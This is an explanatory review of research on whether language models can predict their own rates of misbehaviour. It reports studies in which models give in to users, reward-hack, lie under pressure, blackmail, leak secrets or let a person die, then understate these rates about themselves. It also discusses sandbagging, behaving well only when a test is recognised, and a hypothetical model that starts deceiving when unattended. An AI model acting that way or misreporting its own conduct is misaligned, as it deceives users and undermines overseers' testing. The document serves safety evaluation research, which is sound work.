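| Airline, transfer | Handing the customer over to a human | 7 |
| Agentic misalignment | Blackmailing, leaking secrets or letting a person die | 24 |

For eight of the evaluations, the researchers divided the conditions into a development set and a test set. They used the development set to choose the wording and settings for each method, wrote down what they expected to find, and then scored the test set once. The agentic misalignment evaluation had no development set, so they used settings chosen on the other eight. Nine of their thirteen written expectations held in full and one held in part. The results below come from the test set unless otherwise noted.

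### From one exam subject to a score

This example uses Llama-3.3-70B and chemistry in the sycophancy evaluation. The 0% answers are typical of those Llama gave, but the other numbers are invented.

1. Llama answers 20 chemistry questions and gets 15 right. A user then insists that a different option is correct, and Llama gives up 6 of its 15 correct answers. Its behaviour rate is 40%.
2. In a separate call, the researchers describe the situation and ask in how many of 100 such cases Llama would change its answer. It replies 0%. It also replies 0% when they ask about "a capable AI assistant" instead.
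3. They show Llama each test question together with the user's objection, and ask how likely it is to give in on exactly that item. Its answers average 15%.
4. They take the chemistry rates of the other models and average them, which gives 35%. This *cross-model mean* uses no information from Llama.

The errors for chemistry are 40, 25 and 5 points. The researchers repeat the steps for the other subjects and correlate the predictions with the measured rates. For Llama, the correlation was +0.37 for the cross-model mean and +0.20 for the predictions from exact items. The plain self-report was 0% for every subject, so the researchers count its correlation as zero.

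### Fifteen ways to predict a rate

Each correlation in this table is an average over the 93 model-evaluation pairs with enough reliable variation to score, or over fewer pairs where a method didn't apply to all of them.

| Information used | Prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model's estimate of its own rate | +0.04 |
| | Its estimate for capable AI agents in general | +0.16 |
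| | Its estimate of how often it would put one value before another | +0.09 |
| | Its choice of the likelier of two situations | +0.22 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model's estimate of its own rate | +0.19 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4's estimate from the same examples | +0.28 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4's forecast from the rates set out as one text | +0.30 |
| The exact test items | The model's estimate of its own rate | +0.24 |
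| | Its estimate for capable AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| | The average of other models' estimates about themselves | +0.35 |
| | The model's choice of the likelier of two items | +0.22 |
| Invented stand-in scenarios | The model's measured rate in them | +0.14 |
| | The same, with scenarios based on the test items | +0.11 |
| Other models only | The average of their plain self-reports | +0.10 |
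| | The cross-model mean of their measured rates | +0.53 |

Given only a description, the models could barely predict where they would misbehave more. Their predictions improved when they were shown their record, for example that they had given in on 40% of law questions and 20% of geography questions. But Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, predicted their behaviour better from the same record, with a correlation 0.10 higher (95% interval 0.02 to 0.19).

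Claude Sonnet 4 may be a better forecaster than some of the models it was predicting. Blandfort and Pawar therefore had each of the six smaller models read its own record and those of the other five, on the development set. The record helped about as much when a model read its own (average correlation +0.24) as when it read another's (+0.25).

The exact items helped a little more than the record, but the typical correlation was still only 27% of its noise ceiling, so noisy measurements explain little of the weakness. The models also did no worse when they predicted what AI agents in general would do with the same items. They did 0.03 better on this general question than on the question about themselves, with an interval from 0.03 worse to 0.10 better.

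The average of several other models' answers about themselves did better still, at +0.35. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because averaging cancels some of the individual models' errors. The cross-model mean has the same advantage. It also requires running the test on other models, so it can't replace self-prediction where nobody can run the test. The cross-model mean mainly shows how much of a model's behaviour is shared with other models.

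All nine evaluations use public material, which the models may have seen in training. If so, the questions should have been easier to answer than questions about an unfamiliar situation, so the low correlations probably don't understate how well the models can predict their own behaviour.

### Whose behaviour an answer fits

A fairer test compares each model's predictions with its own behaviour and with other models' behaviour. If GPT-5.5 has special information about its own behaviour, its predictions should match its own measured rates better than they match Llama's. Blandfort and Pawar scored every model's predictions from exact items against every model's behaviour. The predictions correlated at +0.27 with the behaviour of the model that made them and at +0.25 with that of the other models, a self-advantage of 0.02.

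On the development set, the advantage was concentrated in PropensityBench and Capability. The researchers expected the same pattern on the test set, but there the advantage was −0.11 for PropensityBench and +0.03 for Capability.

Different models' plain self-reports also resembled each other more than they resembled the models' own behaviour. On DiscrimEval, the smaller models' reports correlated at +0.74 with one another and at +0.35 with the reporting model's own decisions. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have learned a common picture of AI assistants from text about such assistants, and describe this picture when asked about themselves.

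One result does suggest that models have some private information about themselves. On the development set, the researchers showed models exact exam questions and asked them to predict a named model's accuracy. Predictions correlated with actual accuracy at +0.41 when a model was predicting its own and at +0.21 when it was predicting another model's. However, a model's predictions about other models correlated more strongly with its own accuracy (+0.28) than with theirs (+0.21). A model probably starts working on the answer when it reads a question, and how well that goes affects its prediction whichever model it is asked about. This resembles the self-simulation that Binder and colleagues propose for single replies. It gives the model information about the question it is reading but doesn't require knowledge of how it usually behaves.

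After accounting for the cross-model mean, the predictions from exact items still correlated with behaviour at +0.12 (interval +0.05 to +0.20), mostly because of DiscrimEval and sycophancy. The plain self-reports added nothing detectable. The remaining correlation could reflect self-knowledge, but a model that reads the items carefully could also notice risks that this particular group of other models doesn't share.

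### How much there was to know

A small self-advantage means little if all models behave alike. On an exam where every model finds the same subjects hard, a model with perfect knowledge of itself would also predict the others almost perfectly. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the variation in each evaluation was specific to the model:

$$\text{model-specific share} = 1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

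Here *r*ₚₒₒₗ is the correlation between a model's rates and the cross-model mean, and *c* is the noise ceiling. If the correlation is 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.9, other models account for 44% of the reliable variation and the share is 0.56. The share is an upper limit on what self-knowledge could add, because a model may have a stable habit that it cannot report.

| Evaluation | Model-specific share | Model's prediction about itself | Its prediction about AI agents | Cross-model mean |
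|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.04 | +0.43 | +0.40 | +0.83 |
| Reward hacking | 0.10 | +0.29 | +0.38 | +0.89 |
| PropensityBench | 0.62 | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.46 |
| Airline, transfer | 0.69 | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.38 |
| DiscrimEval | 0.76 | +0.26 | +0.26 | +0.31 |
| Airline, policy | 0.97 | +0.11 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

The two predictions in the table use the exact items. Sycophancy and MASK had intermediate shares.

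DiscrimEval is the best evidence against self-knowledge. The models differ a lot, each decision takes a single reply, and the model sees everything the decision depends on. Asking about "you" still worked no better than asking about AI agents in general. This evidence covers only seven of the twelve entries, because the discrimination rates for the other five were too noisy to score.

The airline results show the opposite. On both measures, the models' predictions about themselves were better than their predictions about AI agents by 0.20. Self-knowledge would produce this pattern, but so could chance, because there are only seven conditions, and two unrelated sets of seven numbers can correlate anywhere between about −0.75 and +0.75. Both measures also come from the same recorded conversations, so they aren't independent evidence.

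The airline and PropensityBench predictions are also hard because the model sees only the start of the task and must forecast many steps of tool use and pressure. A low correlation could come from the difficulty of forecasting a long interaction, even if the model can describe its own tendencies accurately.

### Errors in the stated rates

The stated rates were also inaccurate in absolute terms. Plain self-reports missed the measured rate by 25 percentage points on average, with a signed bias of −19 points. Predictions from exact items missed by 23 points, with a bias of −9, and the cross-model mean missed by 18 points, with a bias of −1.

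The absolute error and the bias together show how much of the error came from understatement and how much from overstatement. For plain self-reports, understatement contributed 22 of the 25 points and overstatement 3. With the exact items, understatement contributed 16 points and overstatement 7. Seeing the items therefore reduced understatement but increased overstatement, so the bias halved while the total error hardly changed.

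Seeing the test items changed the models' bias by different amounts on different evaluations, most clearly on MASK. From a description, the models put their rate of lying under pressure 34 points too low on average. After seeing the test items, they put it 15 points too high. On PropensityBench the bias shrank from −42 to −29 points, and on agentic misalignment it stayed at −33. An average over evaluations hides these differences, so a company can't reliably correct every answer by adding nine points.

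Part of the understatement depends on who the question is about. Models gave lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general, although this didn't make their answers more accurate.

### Running invented scenarios instead of asking

If a model can't describe its own behaviour, a tester might observe it in similar, invented situations. In Blandfort and Pawar, GPT-5.5 wrote 25 short scripts for each condition of most evaluations, based only on the description. The model under test played each script twice, and a grader counted how often the behaviour appeared.

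This prediction method took the most work because a model had to write scripts, the tested model had to produce full replies, and a grader had to read them. It came closer to the measured rates than asking for estimates did, with an average error of 20 points, but its average correlation was only +0.14. A tester could use it to estimate roughly how often the behaviour occurs overall, but not to find the riskiest conditions.

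The rates were also 11 points too low on average. The invented situations put less pressure on the model than the real tests did, and a tester who relied on them would underestimate how often the model misbehaves.

Showing GPT-5.5 the test items made no difference overall on the test set, although it had raised the correlation by 0.22 on the development set. On agentic misalignment, it lowered the correlation from +0.56 to +0.27. When GPT-5.5 saw the original items, it copied their format, an inbox full of emails, but rarely recreated the conflict that leads a model to misbehave. In one original scenario, where a model can let a person die, some models did so in up to 85% of runs, but models behaved well in nearly all of GPT-5.5's imitations of it. When GPT-5.5 had only a description, it wrote scenarios that went straight to the decision.

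The invented scenarios also help check whether models score badly because they imagine different situations from those in the test. If so, their answers should match their behaviour in scenarios written from the same description. On the development set, this happened only for DiscrimEval, where the answers correlated at +0.53 with behaviour in the invented scenarios and +0.35 with behaviour in the test. For reward hacking, the correlations were −0.02 and +0.18, and for sycophancy the answers matched behaviour in neither.

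### Larger models

The data don't settle whether larger models predict their own behaviour better than smaller ones. Blandfort and Pawar compared the two groups on the four evaluations that require only text replies. The correlation for plain self-reports was 0.02 higher for the larger models, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17. Before seeing the results, they had decided to claim that size brings no real advantage only if the interval excluded a gain of 0.05. It didn't, so they report that they found no effect, without claiming that there is none. A gain of 0.17 would be several times the average self-report correlation of 0.04.

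When capability was measured by exam accuracy instead of by dividing the models into two groups, more capable models had somewhat better self-reports (r = +0.48, p ≈ 0.12). This might be a real trend, but it rests on twelve data points, and six of them come from three models that were each counted twice.

Where reasoning improved the larger models' predictions about themselves, it also improved their predictions about AI agents in general. When DeepSeek V4 Pro was shown the exact items, turning reasoning on raised the correlation for its predictions about itself by 0.19 and for the same question about AI agents in general by 0.28. For GPT-5.5, the gains were 0.06 and 0.26. Reasoning seems to improve predictions of what AI assistants in general would do with an item.

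The comparison leaves out the agentic tests because some of the larger models almost never misbehaved in them. The researchers dropped nine combinations because the rate was always zero, and eight of these involved the larger models. The larger models' answers of 0% were right for these tests, but could be wrong for ordinary use if the models behaved well only because they recognised a test.

### Questionnaires that compare models

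Psychological questionnaires ask for ratings instead of frequencies. A model might rate "I tend to add disclaimers" 4 out of 5, but a 4 doesn't correspond to any particular percentage of replies. Researchers can check whether higher ratings go with more of the behaviour, but they can't calculate how many percentage points the model was off by.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared models with one another, whereas Blandfort and Pawar compared situations within each model. Suppose model P gives in on 10% of arithmetic questions and 30% of law questions, model Q gives in on 40% and 60%, and both estimate their own rates as 10% and 30%. Both rank the subjects correctly, but their identical estimates can't show that Q gives in more often. A model can rank the subjects using general knowledge about AI assistants,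 but it can't use that knowledge alone to work out whether it gives in more often than another model.

Earlier studies had mostly used human personality tests, which may not describe how language models differ. Contreras instead wrote 300 items about behaviours such as refusing harmless requests, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers formed five traits. He then collected 2,500 replies to everyday requests and had 151 people rate a sample of 300. Three models judged the full set, except that none rated replies from its own developer's models.

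| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Human and model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts and engages) | +0.18 | +0.59 |
| Deference (withholds its own judgment) | −0.10 | +0.25 |
| Guardedness (refuses doubtful requests) | −0.14 | +0.63 |
| Boldness (original and opinionated) | +0.10 | +0.55 |
| Verbosity (adds disclaimers and offers) | +0.40 | +0.53 |
| *Average* | +0.09 | +0.51 |

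The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the ratings can't explain this low correlation, because they were reliable enough to allow correlations of at least 0.55. The most telling result was for guardedness, where people and judges largely agreed on which models were cautious, but the models' own descriptions didn't predict this at all. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average.

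Verbosity was the partial exception, but its interval (−0.18 to +0.70) includes zero. Models that called themselves verbose didn't write noticeably more words (r = 0.12), so the self-reports may reflect unrequested additions more than length.

The self-reports were very consistent when Contreras repeated the same statements. But when he replaced the statements with multiple-choice scenarios about the same behaviours, the new ranking of the models was unrelated to the original one (r = −0.07). Consistent answers to a repeated question therefore don't show that a model would describe itself the same way in another format.

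Using model judges can also make self-reports look more accurate than they are. For responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings and 0.18 with people's ratings. The difference was significant (p = 0.04), but it was one of several comparisons and Contreras treats it as suggestive.

### When questionnaires do predict behaviour

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, found much higher correlations when they asked about the exact behaviour they then tested. Before a card game, for example, they asked whether the model intended to flip cards carefully. Such questions come from the theory of planned behaviour, which links what people do to their intentions, their attitudes and the expectations of others. In people, intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47, while correlations for broad personality traits rarely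 exceed 0.20.

The researchers ran 11 models on four tasks. They used 54 configurations of each model, varying the temperature, random seed, system prompt and questionnaire version. They then checked whether the configurations that reported a stronger intention or attitude also showed more of the behaviour, once with the questionnaire and the task in the same conversation and once with them in separate conversations. The last column of the table shows whether the same configurations behaved similarly both times.

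| Task | Correlation, same conversation | Correlation, separate conversations | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.45 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.98 |

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the average for the first three tasks was about 0.40, close to the human figure. Questions about broad personality traits predicted nothing. For sycophancy, the link disappeared when the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations.

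This may be because the models' behaviour differed between the two set-ups, even though their answers about sycophancy were fairly consistent (+0.59, last column). Asking a model about a behaviour seems to lead it to adopt that behaviour for the rest of the conversation, so the questionnaire partly causes the behaviour it appears to predict. A developer who asks a model about sycophancy and then tests it in the same chat would overestimate how well the model's answers predict its behaviour.

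The honesty task gave the strongest positive result, because most of the correlation between self-description and behaviour remained when the two were measured in separate conversations. But both conversations used the same temperature, seed and system prompt. If a system prompt makes a model both describe itself as careful and act carefully, the two will correlate even if the model cannot estimate how often it acts carefully. The result shows that changing the settings can change the description and the behaviour together. Across all tasks, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations.

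The negative correlation for implicit bias was just as stable. Configurations that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes produced more of them. A tester could use the answers to predict behaviour after measuring this relationship, but would be badly misled by taking them at face value.

Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models character descriptions, to see whether a fixed identity would help. The models' self-descriptions became more varied and usually more consistent, but the link between self-description and behaviour did not return in any of the nine models that had lost it. Giving an assistant a personality may therefore change how it describes itself much more than how it behaves.

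These results fit with those of Blandfort and Pawar, who asked their questions separately from the tests and kept each model's settings fixed. This removes the influence of the questionnaire and of shared changes in settings. For sycophancy, they found a correlation of +0.03 from a description alone.

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, examines whether models' preferences between entities influence what they later do. Earlier experiments had usually told the model how to act, so they may have measured obedience instead. This matters for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, because a model can't strategically pursue its own goals unless its preferences affect its behaviour.

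Blandfort and Pawar count this study among those in which stated preferences predicted behaviour in particular settings. They object that such studies don't compare these predictions with ones made without consulting the model. If most models prefer the same entities and act accordingly, one model's stated preferences will also predict another's behaviour. The objection matters if the study is meant to show self-knowledge. It matters much less for Slama and colleagues' question, because a preference can influence a model's behaviour even if every other model shares it.

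A model's preferences don't always influence its behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between the two, though it notes that preference-seeking could appear in untested settings. Even when a preference does guide behaviour, it only shows which option the model favours. To learn whether the model picks that option in 60% or 95% of runs, a tester has to ask the model for the rate or measure it.

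## Experiments on question wording

Even a model with a perfect estimate of its behaviour would answer differently worded questions differently. Suppose it gives up a correct answer in 30% of runs when a user objects:

| Wording | Short prompt | Accurate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Would you | "Would you change your answer?" | No |
| How likely | "How likely are you to change your answer?" | 30% |
| Out of 100 | "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you change your answer?" | 30 |
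| Which of two | "In which of these two situations are you more likely to change your answer?" | The riskier one |
| List with probabilities | "List the possible responses with their probabilities." | Keep the answer 70%, change it 30% |

Blandfort and Pawar use the "out of 100" form for their basic question. When they show the model an exact test item, they write "Predict your own outcome on exactly this item" and ask for a probability. For their forced choice, they describe two situations and ask the model to reply with "A" or "B".

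The "out of 100" question still contains the words "would you", so it can draw a policy answer instead of an estimate.

### "You" or "an AI assistant"

In their main study, Blandfort and Pawar compared questions about "you" with a *generic-subject question*, which asks about capable AI agents in general. The generic version also had an extra introduction and asked about 100 agents in the same situation instead of 100 situations, which might by itself lead a model to give a percentage between 0 and 100. It still described the situation in the second person, so a model could have imagined itself there and reported what it would do.

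To separate these effects, they ran a further experiment with the six smaller models on the development set, varying the subject of the final question and the wording of the description independently. In the sycophancy test, for example, the third-person description is about an assistant whose user disagrees with its answer. The final question asks in how many of 100 such situations "you" or "a typical capable AI assistant" would change the answer.

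| Description written about | Question about | Answers of exactly 0 | Same answer for every condition | Correlation with behaviour | Correlation when shown exact items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You" | You | 72% | 29% | +0.11 | +0.32 |
| "You" | An AI assistant | 49% | 12% | +0.19 | +0.37 |
| An AI assistant | You | 75% | 35% | +0.07 | +0.37 |
| An AI assistant | An AI assistant | 54% | 17% | +0.06 | +0.38 |
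| "You" (original generic version) | AI agents in general | 49% | 6% | +0.18 | +0.34 |

The third, fourth and fifth columns are for questions that give only a description. The fourth column shows the share of model-evaluation pairs in which the model gave the same number throughout.

Changing only the subject of the final question, from "you" to an AI assistant, cut the share of zeros from 72% to 49% and raised the correlation by 0.08 (interval 0.01 to 0.16). The original generic version scored about the same as this one, so neither its introduction nor its 100 agents explain its advantage.

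Fewer zeros didn't always mean better predictions. With the third-person description, changing the subject cut the zeros from 75% to 54% but left the correlation about the same. Rewriting the description in the third person lowered the correlation for the generic question by 0.13, more than changing the subject ever raised it. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the rewritten description is simply a worse prompt. When the models saw the exact items, none of the differences between wordings was clear.

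On the exact items, a model answered exactly 0 about itself and something higher about an AI assistant in 27% of cases, and the reverse happened in 3%. Blandfort and Pawar read the answers that changed most. When asked "would you", the model stated a rule, such as "I would not", and answered 0. When asked about an AI assistant, the same model reasoned that a typical assistant gives a lot of weight to a confident user, and predicted 100. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models state a policy when asked about "you" and estimate a frequency when asked about a generic subject.

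The zeros support this reading, but the quoted reasoning comes from the most extreme cases, so it doesn't show how often models reason this way. Models also estimated frequencies in some answers about "you". One wrote that "some instances of the AI would succumb".

A policy answer could still contain some self-knowledge. If it does, a model that misbehaves more than others in some condition should give a higher answer about itself than about assistants, relative to the difference it shows in other conditions. Blandfort and Pawar tested this by correlating the difference between the two answers with the difference between the model's own misbehaviour rate and the cross-model mean. The four correlations ranged from −0.03 to +0.05, and all their intervals included zero.

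The answers about "you" are lower than the generic ones, and they also rank the conditions differently. When the description used "you", the answers to the two questions about exact items correlated at only +0.43 across conditions. The two questions are about equally accurate, but a tester can't turn one set of answers into the other by adding a fixed number of points.

### The flattering shift

On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the models' answers about themselves were on average 15 percentage points lower than their answers about AI agents in general (interval 11 to 19). When the models could see the exact items, the difference was 9 points (interval 7 to 12). The table gives the signed bias, in percentage points, for questions with only a description. Some differences look one point off because of rounding.

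| Evaluation | Bias, "you" | Bias, AI agents in general | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 | −32 |
| Agentic misalignment | −33 | −17 | −17 |
| MASK | −34 | −19 | −14 |
| Sycophancy | −8 | +5 | −13 |
| Airline, policy | −12 | −5 | −6 |
| PropensityBench | −42 | −35 | −6 |
| Capability | −8 | −15 | +7 |

For exam accuracy, where a high rate reflects well on the model, the word "you" raised the estimates instead of lowering them. But flattery may not explain all of the shift. The models also gave rates 27 points lower for themselves when asked how often they would hand an airline customer over to a human, which isn't clearly good or bad. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so they present it as descriptive.

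They recommend the generic question with exact items as the best-calibrated form they found for when a tester has to ask. The average bias supports this, at −2 points for the generic question and −9 for the question about "you". But the average size of the error was nearly the same, at 24 points for the generic question and 23 for the other. On reward hacking, the answers from a description were almost unbiased for "you" and far too high for AI agents in general. The generic question is therefore better for estimating an average over many kinds of behaviour, where errors in opposite directions cancel, but it is no more accurate for a particular situation.

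Explaining the test to the model can make its answers worse. Blandfort and Pawar added a description of how each test works to the question about "you", without showing any items. For reward hacking, this description makes clear that the behaviour means choosing a wrong answer for points. Gemini's average estimate fell from 75% to 0%, and DeepSeek's from 44% to 8%. On PropensityBench, five of the six models answered 0 for every condition even when told in full how the pressure would build up. The description raised the correlation only for exam accuracy, by 0.07. Over the 17 model-evaluation pairs that can be compared, it lowered the correlation by 0.06.

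When the question used slang and added that models do this all the time, Llama 4 Maverick no longer answered 0 for every PropensityBench condition, and its answers correlated with its behaviour at +0.47. The other models that Blandfort and Pawar tried responded to the same prompt with zeros or noise. Across all the variants, however, prompts that pushed models towards answers above zero lowered the correlation. A tester can easily get a model to say 10% instead of 0%, but the higher estimates may not show in which conditions the behaviour is more common.

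### What the zeros mean

A model that answers zero could be reporting its most likely behaviour, stating a policy, or denying the behaviour despite having a higher estimate.

The models don't seem to report the most likely outcome for everything. They answer most exam questions correctly, so reporting the most likely outcome would mean putting their accuracy at 100% in most subjects and overestimating it on average. Given only a description, they instead underestimate it by 8 points.

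The zeros for harmful behaviour are unlikely to all be accurate mode-type reports, given the rates measured on PropensityBench and in Anthropic's scenarios, where they reached 85%. Any zero for a behaviour with a rate above 50% must be a policy answer, a denial or an honest mistake.

The reward-hacking answers are more likely to be statements of policy than summaries of behaviour. "Choose the option worth the most points" may sound like following instructions, while "choose an answer you believe is wrong" sounds like cheating. Gemini's drop from 75% to 0% fits what one would expect if it answered according to what it thought it should do. Better information could also change an honest estimate, but the fuller description named the behaviour that the tester measured, and a drop to exactly 0% on average would be a strange result of learning more about that behaviour.

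Llama's zeros in the sycophancy test are harder to classify because Blandfort and Pawar's published averages don't show the number of subjects, out of 23, in which Llama gave in more than half the time. If there were none, all 23 zeros correctly describe the most likely outcome. The released rates for individual subjects would settle this.

### Ignorance or concealment

A question that makes admission easier should produce better answers if a model answers 0 to hide a behaviour, but no wording will help much if the model can't predict its own behaviour.

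Survey researchers use *list experiments* to study things people won't admit to directly. Respondents say how many items on a list apply to them, but not which ones. Suppose a tester repeatedly asks a model how many of four harmless behaviours it would show, and the answers average 2.1. When the tester adds a fifth behaviour, leaking a document, the answers average 2.4. The difference of 0.3 implies that the model would leak the document 30% of the time.

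Blandfort and Pawar gave the six smaller models a deniable way to answer on four evaluations, with 100 runs for each condition. This took about half of all their prediction calls. The resulting estimates had an average correlation of 0.00 with behaviour (interval −0.09 to +0.10). They conclude that giving models a deniable way to answer doesn't reveal self-knowledge.

This conclusion may be too strong. In a survey, the technique averages over many people, only some of whom engage in the behaviour in question. Here the same model answers every time, so the method recovers a rate of 30% only if the model includes leaking in about 30% of its counts. A model that counts only what it would most likely do will leave leaking out every time, and the result will be 0% even if the model's estimate is accurate and it isn't concealing anything.

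Other ways of making admission easier also did little:

- The *honesty nudge* is an extra sentence that asks for "how you would actually act", not what the tester might want to hear. Blandfort and Pawar calculated what would happen if they chose the better setting, with or without the nudge, for every model and evaluation after seeing the results. Even this would raise the average correlation by only 0.07.
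- Promises of anonymity and third-person framings left the zeros in place.
- Randomised response, another survey technique that lets respondents answer without clearly admitting anything, worked for one model in the sycophancy test (+0.47). That model didn't disclose its rates, however. It chose the evasive answer more often in some subjects than in others, and this turned out to be informative.

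Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that these changes to the model's incentives can't fully distinguish ignorance from deliberate misreporting. A model determined to hide its behaviour could also do so in a list experiment.

A forced choice, in which the model picks the riskier of two situations without stating a rate, gives better evidence that models withhold information about their own behaviour. The average correlation was +0.22, compared with +0.04 for plain self-reports. On PropensityBench, where the plain question had produced only zeros, it was +0.21. The models could therefore tell to some extent where misuse was more likely, even though their stated rates didn't show it.

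Reasoning seems to help with these choices. With reasoning on, the average correlation rose from +0.26 to +0.42 for Claude Sonnet 5, from +0.12 to +0.39 for GPT-5.5, and from +0.01 to +0.45 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the two settings don't cover exactly the same evaluations for every model. Comparing two situations may also be easier than estimating a rate.

However, the models may not be withholding knowledge of themselves. On PropensityBench, the question about AI agents in general reached +0.26, slightly more than the forced choice. When Blandfort and Pawar asked each of the six smaller models about the others by name, the answer was 0 for every named model. A model protecting its own reputation would have no obvious reason to protect its competitors as well. A simpler explanation is that models avoid accusing any particular assistant of misconduct but answer more freely about assistants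 in general.

In the sycophancy test, some models also rated themselves firmest in the subjects where they gave in most. Blandfort and Pawar used measured rates from other subjects to decide when to reverse a model's answers, which raised the correlation for forced choices between exact items from +0.23 to +0.35. A tester can therefore get information from these backwards answers, but only after measuring some of the behaviour.

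An honest model could also be dangerously wrong about itself. Suppose a model follows its instructions as long as people check its work, but would start to deceive them after running unattended for weeks. In an ordinary chat, it may be unable to predict this change. If so, it will sincerely answer 0% when a tester asks how often it would deceive its users. Lie detection won't reveal the problem, because the model isn't lying.

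Such a model might detect the problem by studying its own record, but copies of a model often don't share memories, so the copy that answers may have no access to what another copy did. Even a model that detects its own cheating on a test may not infer from this that it would do something much worse later. Testers who put the model in many unusual situations could identify its tendencies before the model does. A more capable model may be better at examining its own behaviour, but an answer of "I would never do that" is weak evidence until someone has shown that the model can predict its behaviour in unfamiliar conditions.

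### Letting the model say "it depends"

A forced choice can make a model look more decided than it is. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied this with 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. They measured *stated preferences* by asking which of two values matters more, and *revealed preferences* by having the model choose between two actions in 3,000 written dilemmas. They ranked the values by each measure and calculated the correlation between the rankings.

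In one version, the model had to pick a side in both parts. In the others, it could also answer that the two were equal or that it depends, either only in the questions about values or in both parts. Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings.

| Neutral answers allowed | Match between the rankings |
|---|---|
| Neither part | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Questions about values only | Much higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
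| Both parts | Near zero or negative for many models |

Allowing neutral answers about values removes comparisons in which the model has only a weak preference, and the remaining preferences better predict its choices in the dilemmas. When neutral answers were allowed, stated preferences also matched choices more closely in more capable models, among the 16 with a score on a general capability index (ρ = 0.58, p = 0.02). This pattern was absent when the models had to pick a side.

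The match disappears when the dilemmas also allow neutral answers, because many models then rarely choose a side. This doesn't mean that their values and actions conflict. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, and a model that answers "it depends" for 90% of them leaves only 12 pairs for the ranking. In the questions about values, the share of neutral answers ranged from 48% to 100%, so some rankings are based on very little data. The higher match in the middle row therefore applies only to comparisons where the model chooses a side.

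Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking of values into its system prompt before giving it the dilemmas. This rarely made the model's choices match its ranking more closely and often made them match less, including for all the Claude models.

The study measures revealed preferences through choices in written dilemmas, with one deterministic answer to each, so it doesn't show how often a model would act on a value over repeated runs. It does show that testers should record "it depends" separately, because a forced yes or no from a model with no settled tendency looks the same as an answer from a model that always behaves that way.

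### Words instead of numbers

A model may answer a "how likely" question with a word such as "unlikely", which the tester then has to translate into a rate. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to put numbers on eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", ten times each. They compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people.

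The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, and gave nearly the same numbers as people for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people. People also disagree most about this word, since some take it to mean almost no chance and others about half. Most models also gave higher numbers than people for "unlikely" and "improbable". If a tester converts a model's "unlikely" to a number using a table made for people, the result will usually be lower than the number the model would have given.

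"Likely" and "probable" also shifted upwards, but by less. The extra shift for the negative words was about 2 points and only borderline significant, so Petridis and colleagues treat it as suggestive. Models also differed widely, so it is safer to ask the model under test for its own translation than to rely on the average.

In another test, Petridis and colleagues gave a model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number the word stands for. Most models returned a number reasonably close to the first one, but a few did no better than chance. In early trials, some models reversed the scale and gave higher numbers to less likely events. The final prompts therefore state what 0, 50 and 100 mean, a precaution that would also suit questions about a model's own behaviour.

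The study tests what the words mean to a model. It doesn't test whether a model that calls its own misconduct "unlikely" is right.

### Asking for the whole distribution

*Verbalized Sampling*, a paper submitted to the 2026 ICLR conference, asks a model for several responses and a probability for each, to get more varied replies from models that otherwise repeat themselves. An example prompt is "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities", followed by a request for a joke about coffee.

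The paper traces part of this repetition to the people whose ratings companies use to train models. In 6,874 pairs of equally correct responses, raters tended to prefer the one with more typical wording. Among responses that are otherwise equally good, a model trained on such ratings should then produce response *y* to prompt *x* with probability

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

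Here π_ref is the model before this training, *α* is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text, and *β* controls how closely the training keeps the model to its earlier behaviour. If *α* and *β* are equal, *γ* is 2, which has the same effect as halving the temperature. With two possible responses, the probability of one would then fall from 30% to about 16%.

According to the paper, the most likely reply to a request for one joke is the most typical joke, while the most likely reply to a request for a distribution of jokes is close to the range of jokes the model learned before this training. In creative writing, asking for a distribution made replies 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly.

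Despite this success, the same prompt may be unsuitable for self-prediction. In the paper's illustration, a direct request produces the same joke about a mugged coffee five times out of five. The request for a distribution produces five other jokes, with probabilities between 7% and 18%. A calibrated prediction of the model's answer to the direct request would give the mugging joke a probability of nearly 100%. The prompt is meant to recover the variety of the earlier model, whereas a tester wants to know how often the current model gives each reply. The experiments cover creative writing, simulated dialogue, synthetic data and open-ended questions, but don't compare the stated probabilities with the rates of behaviours such as giving in to a user.

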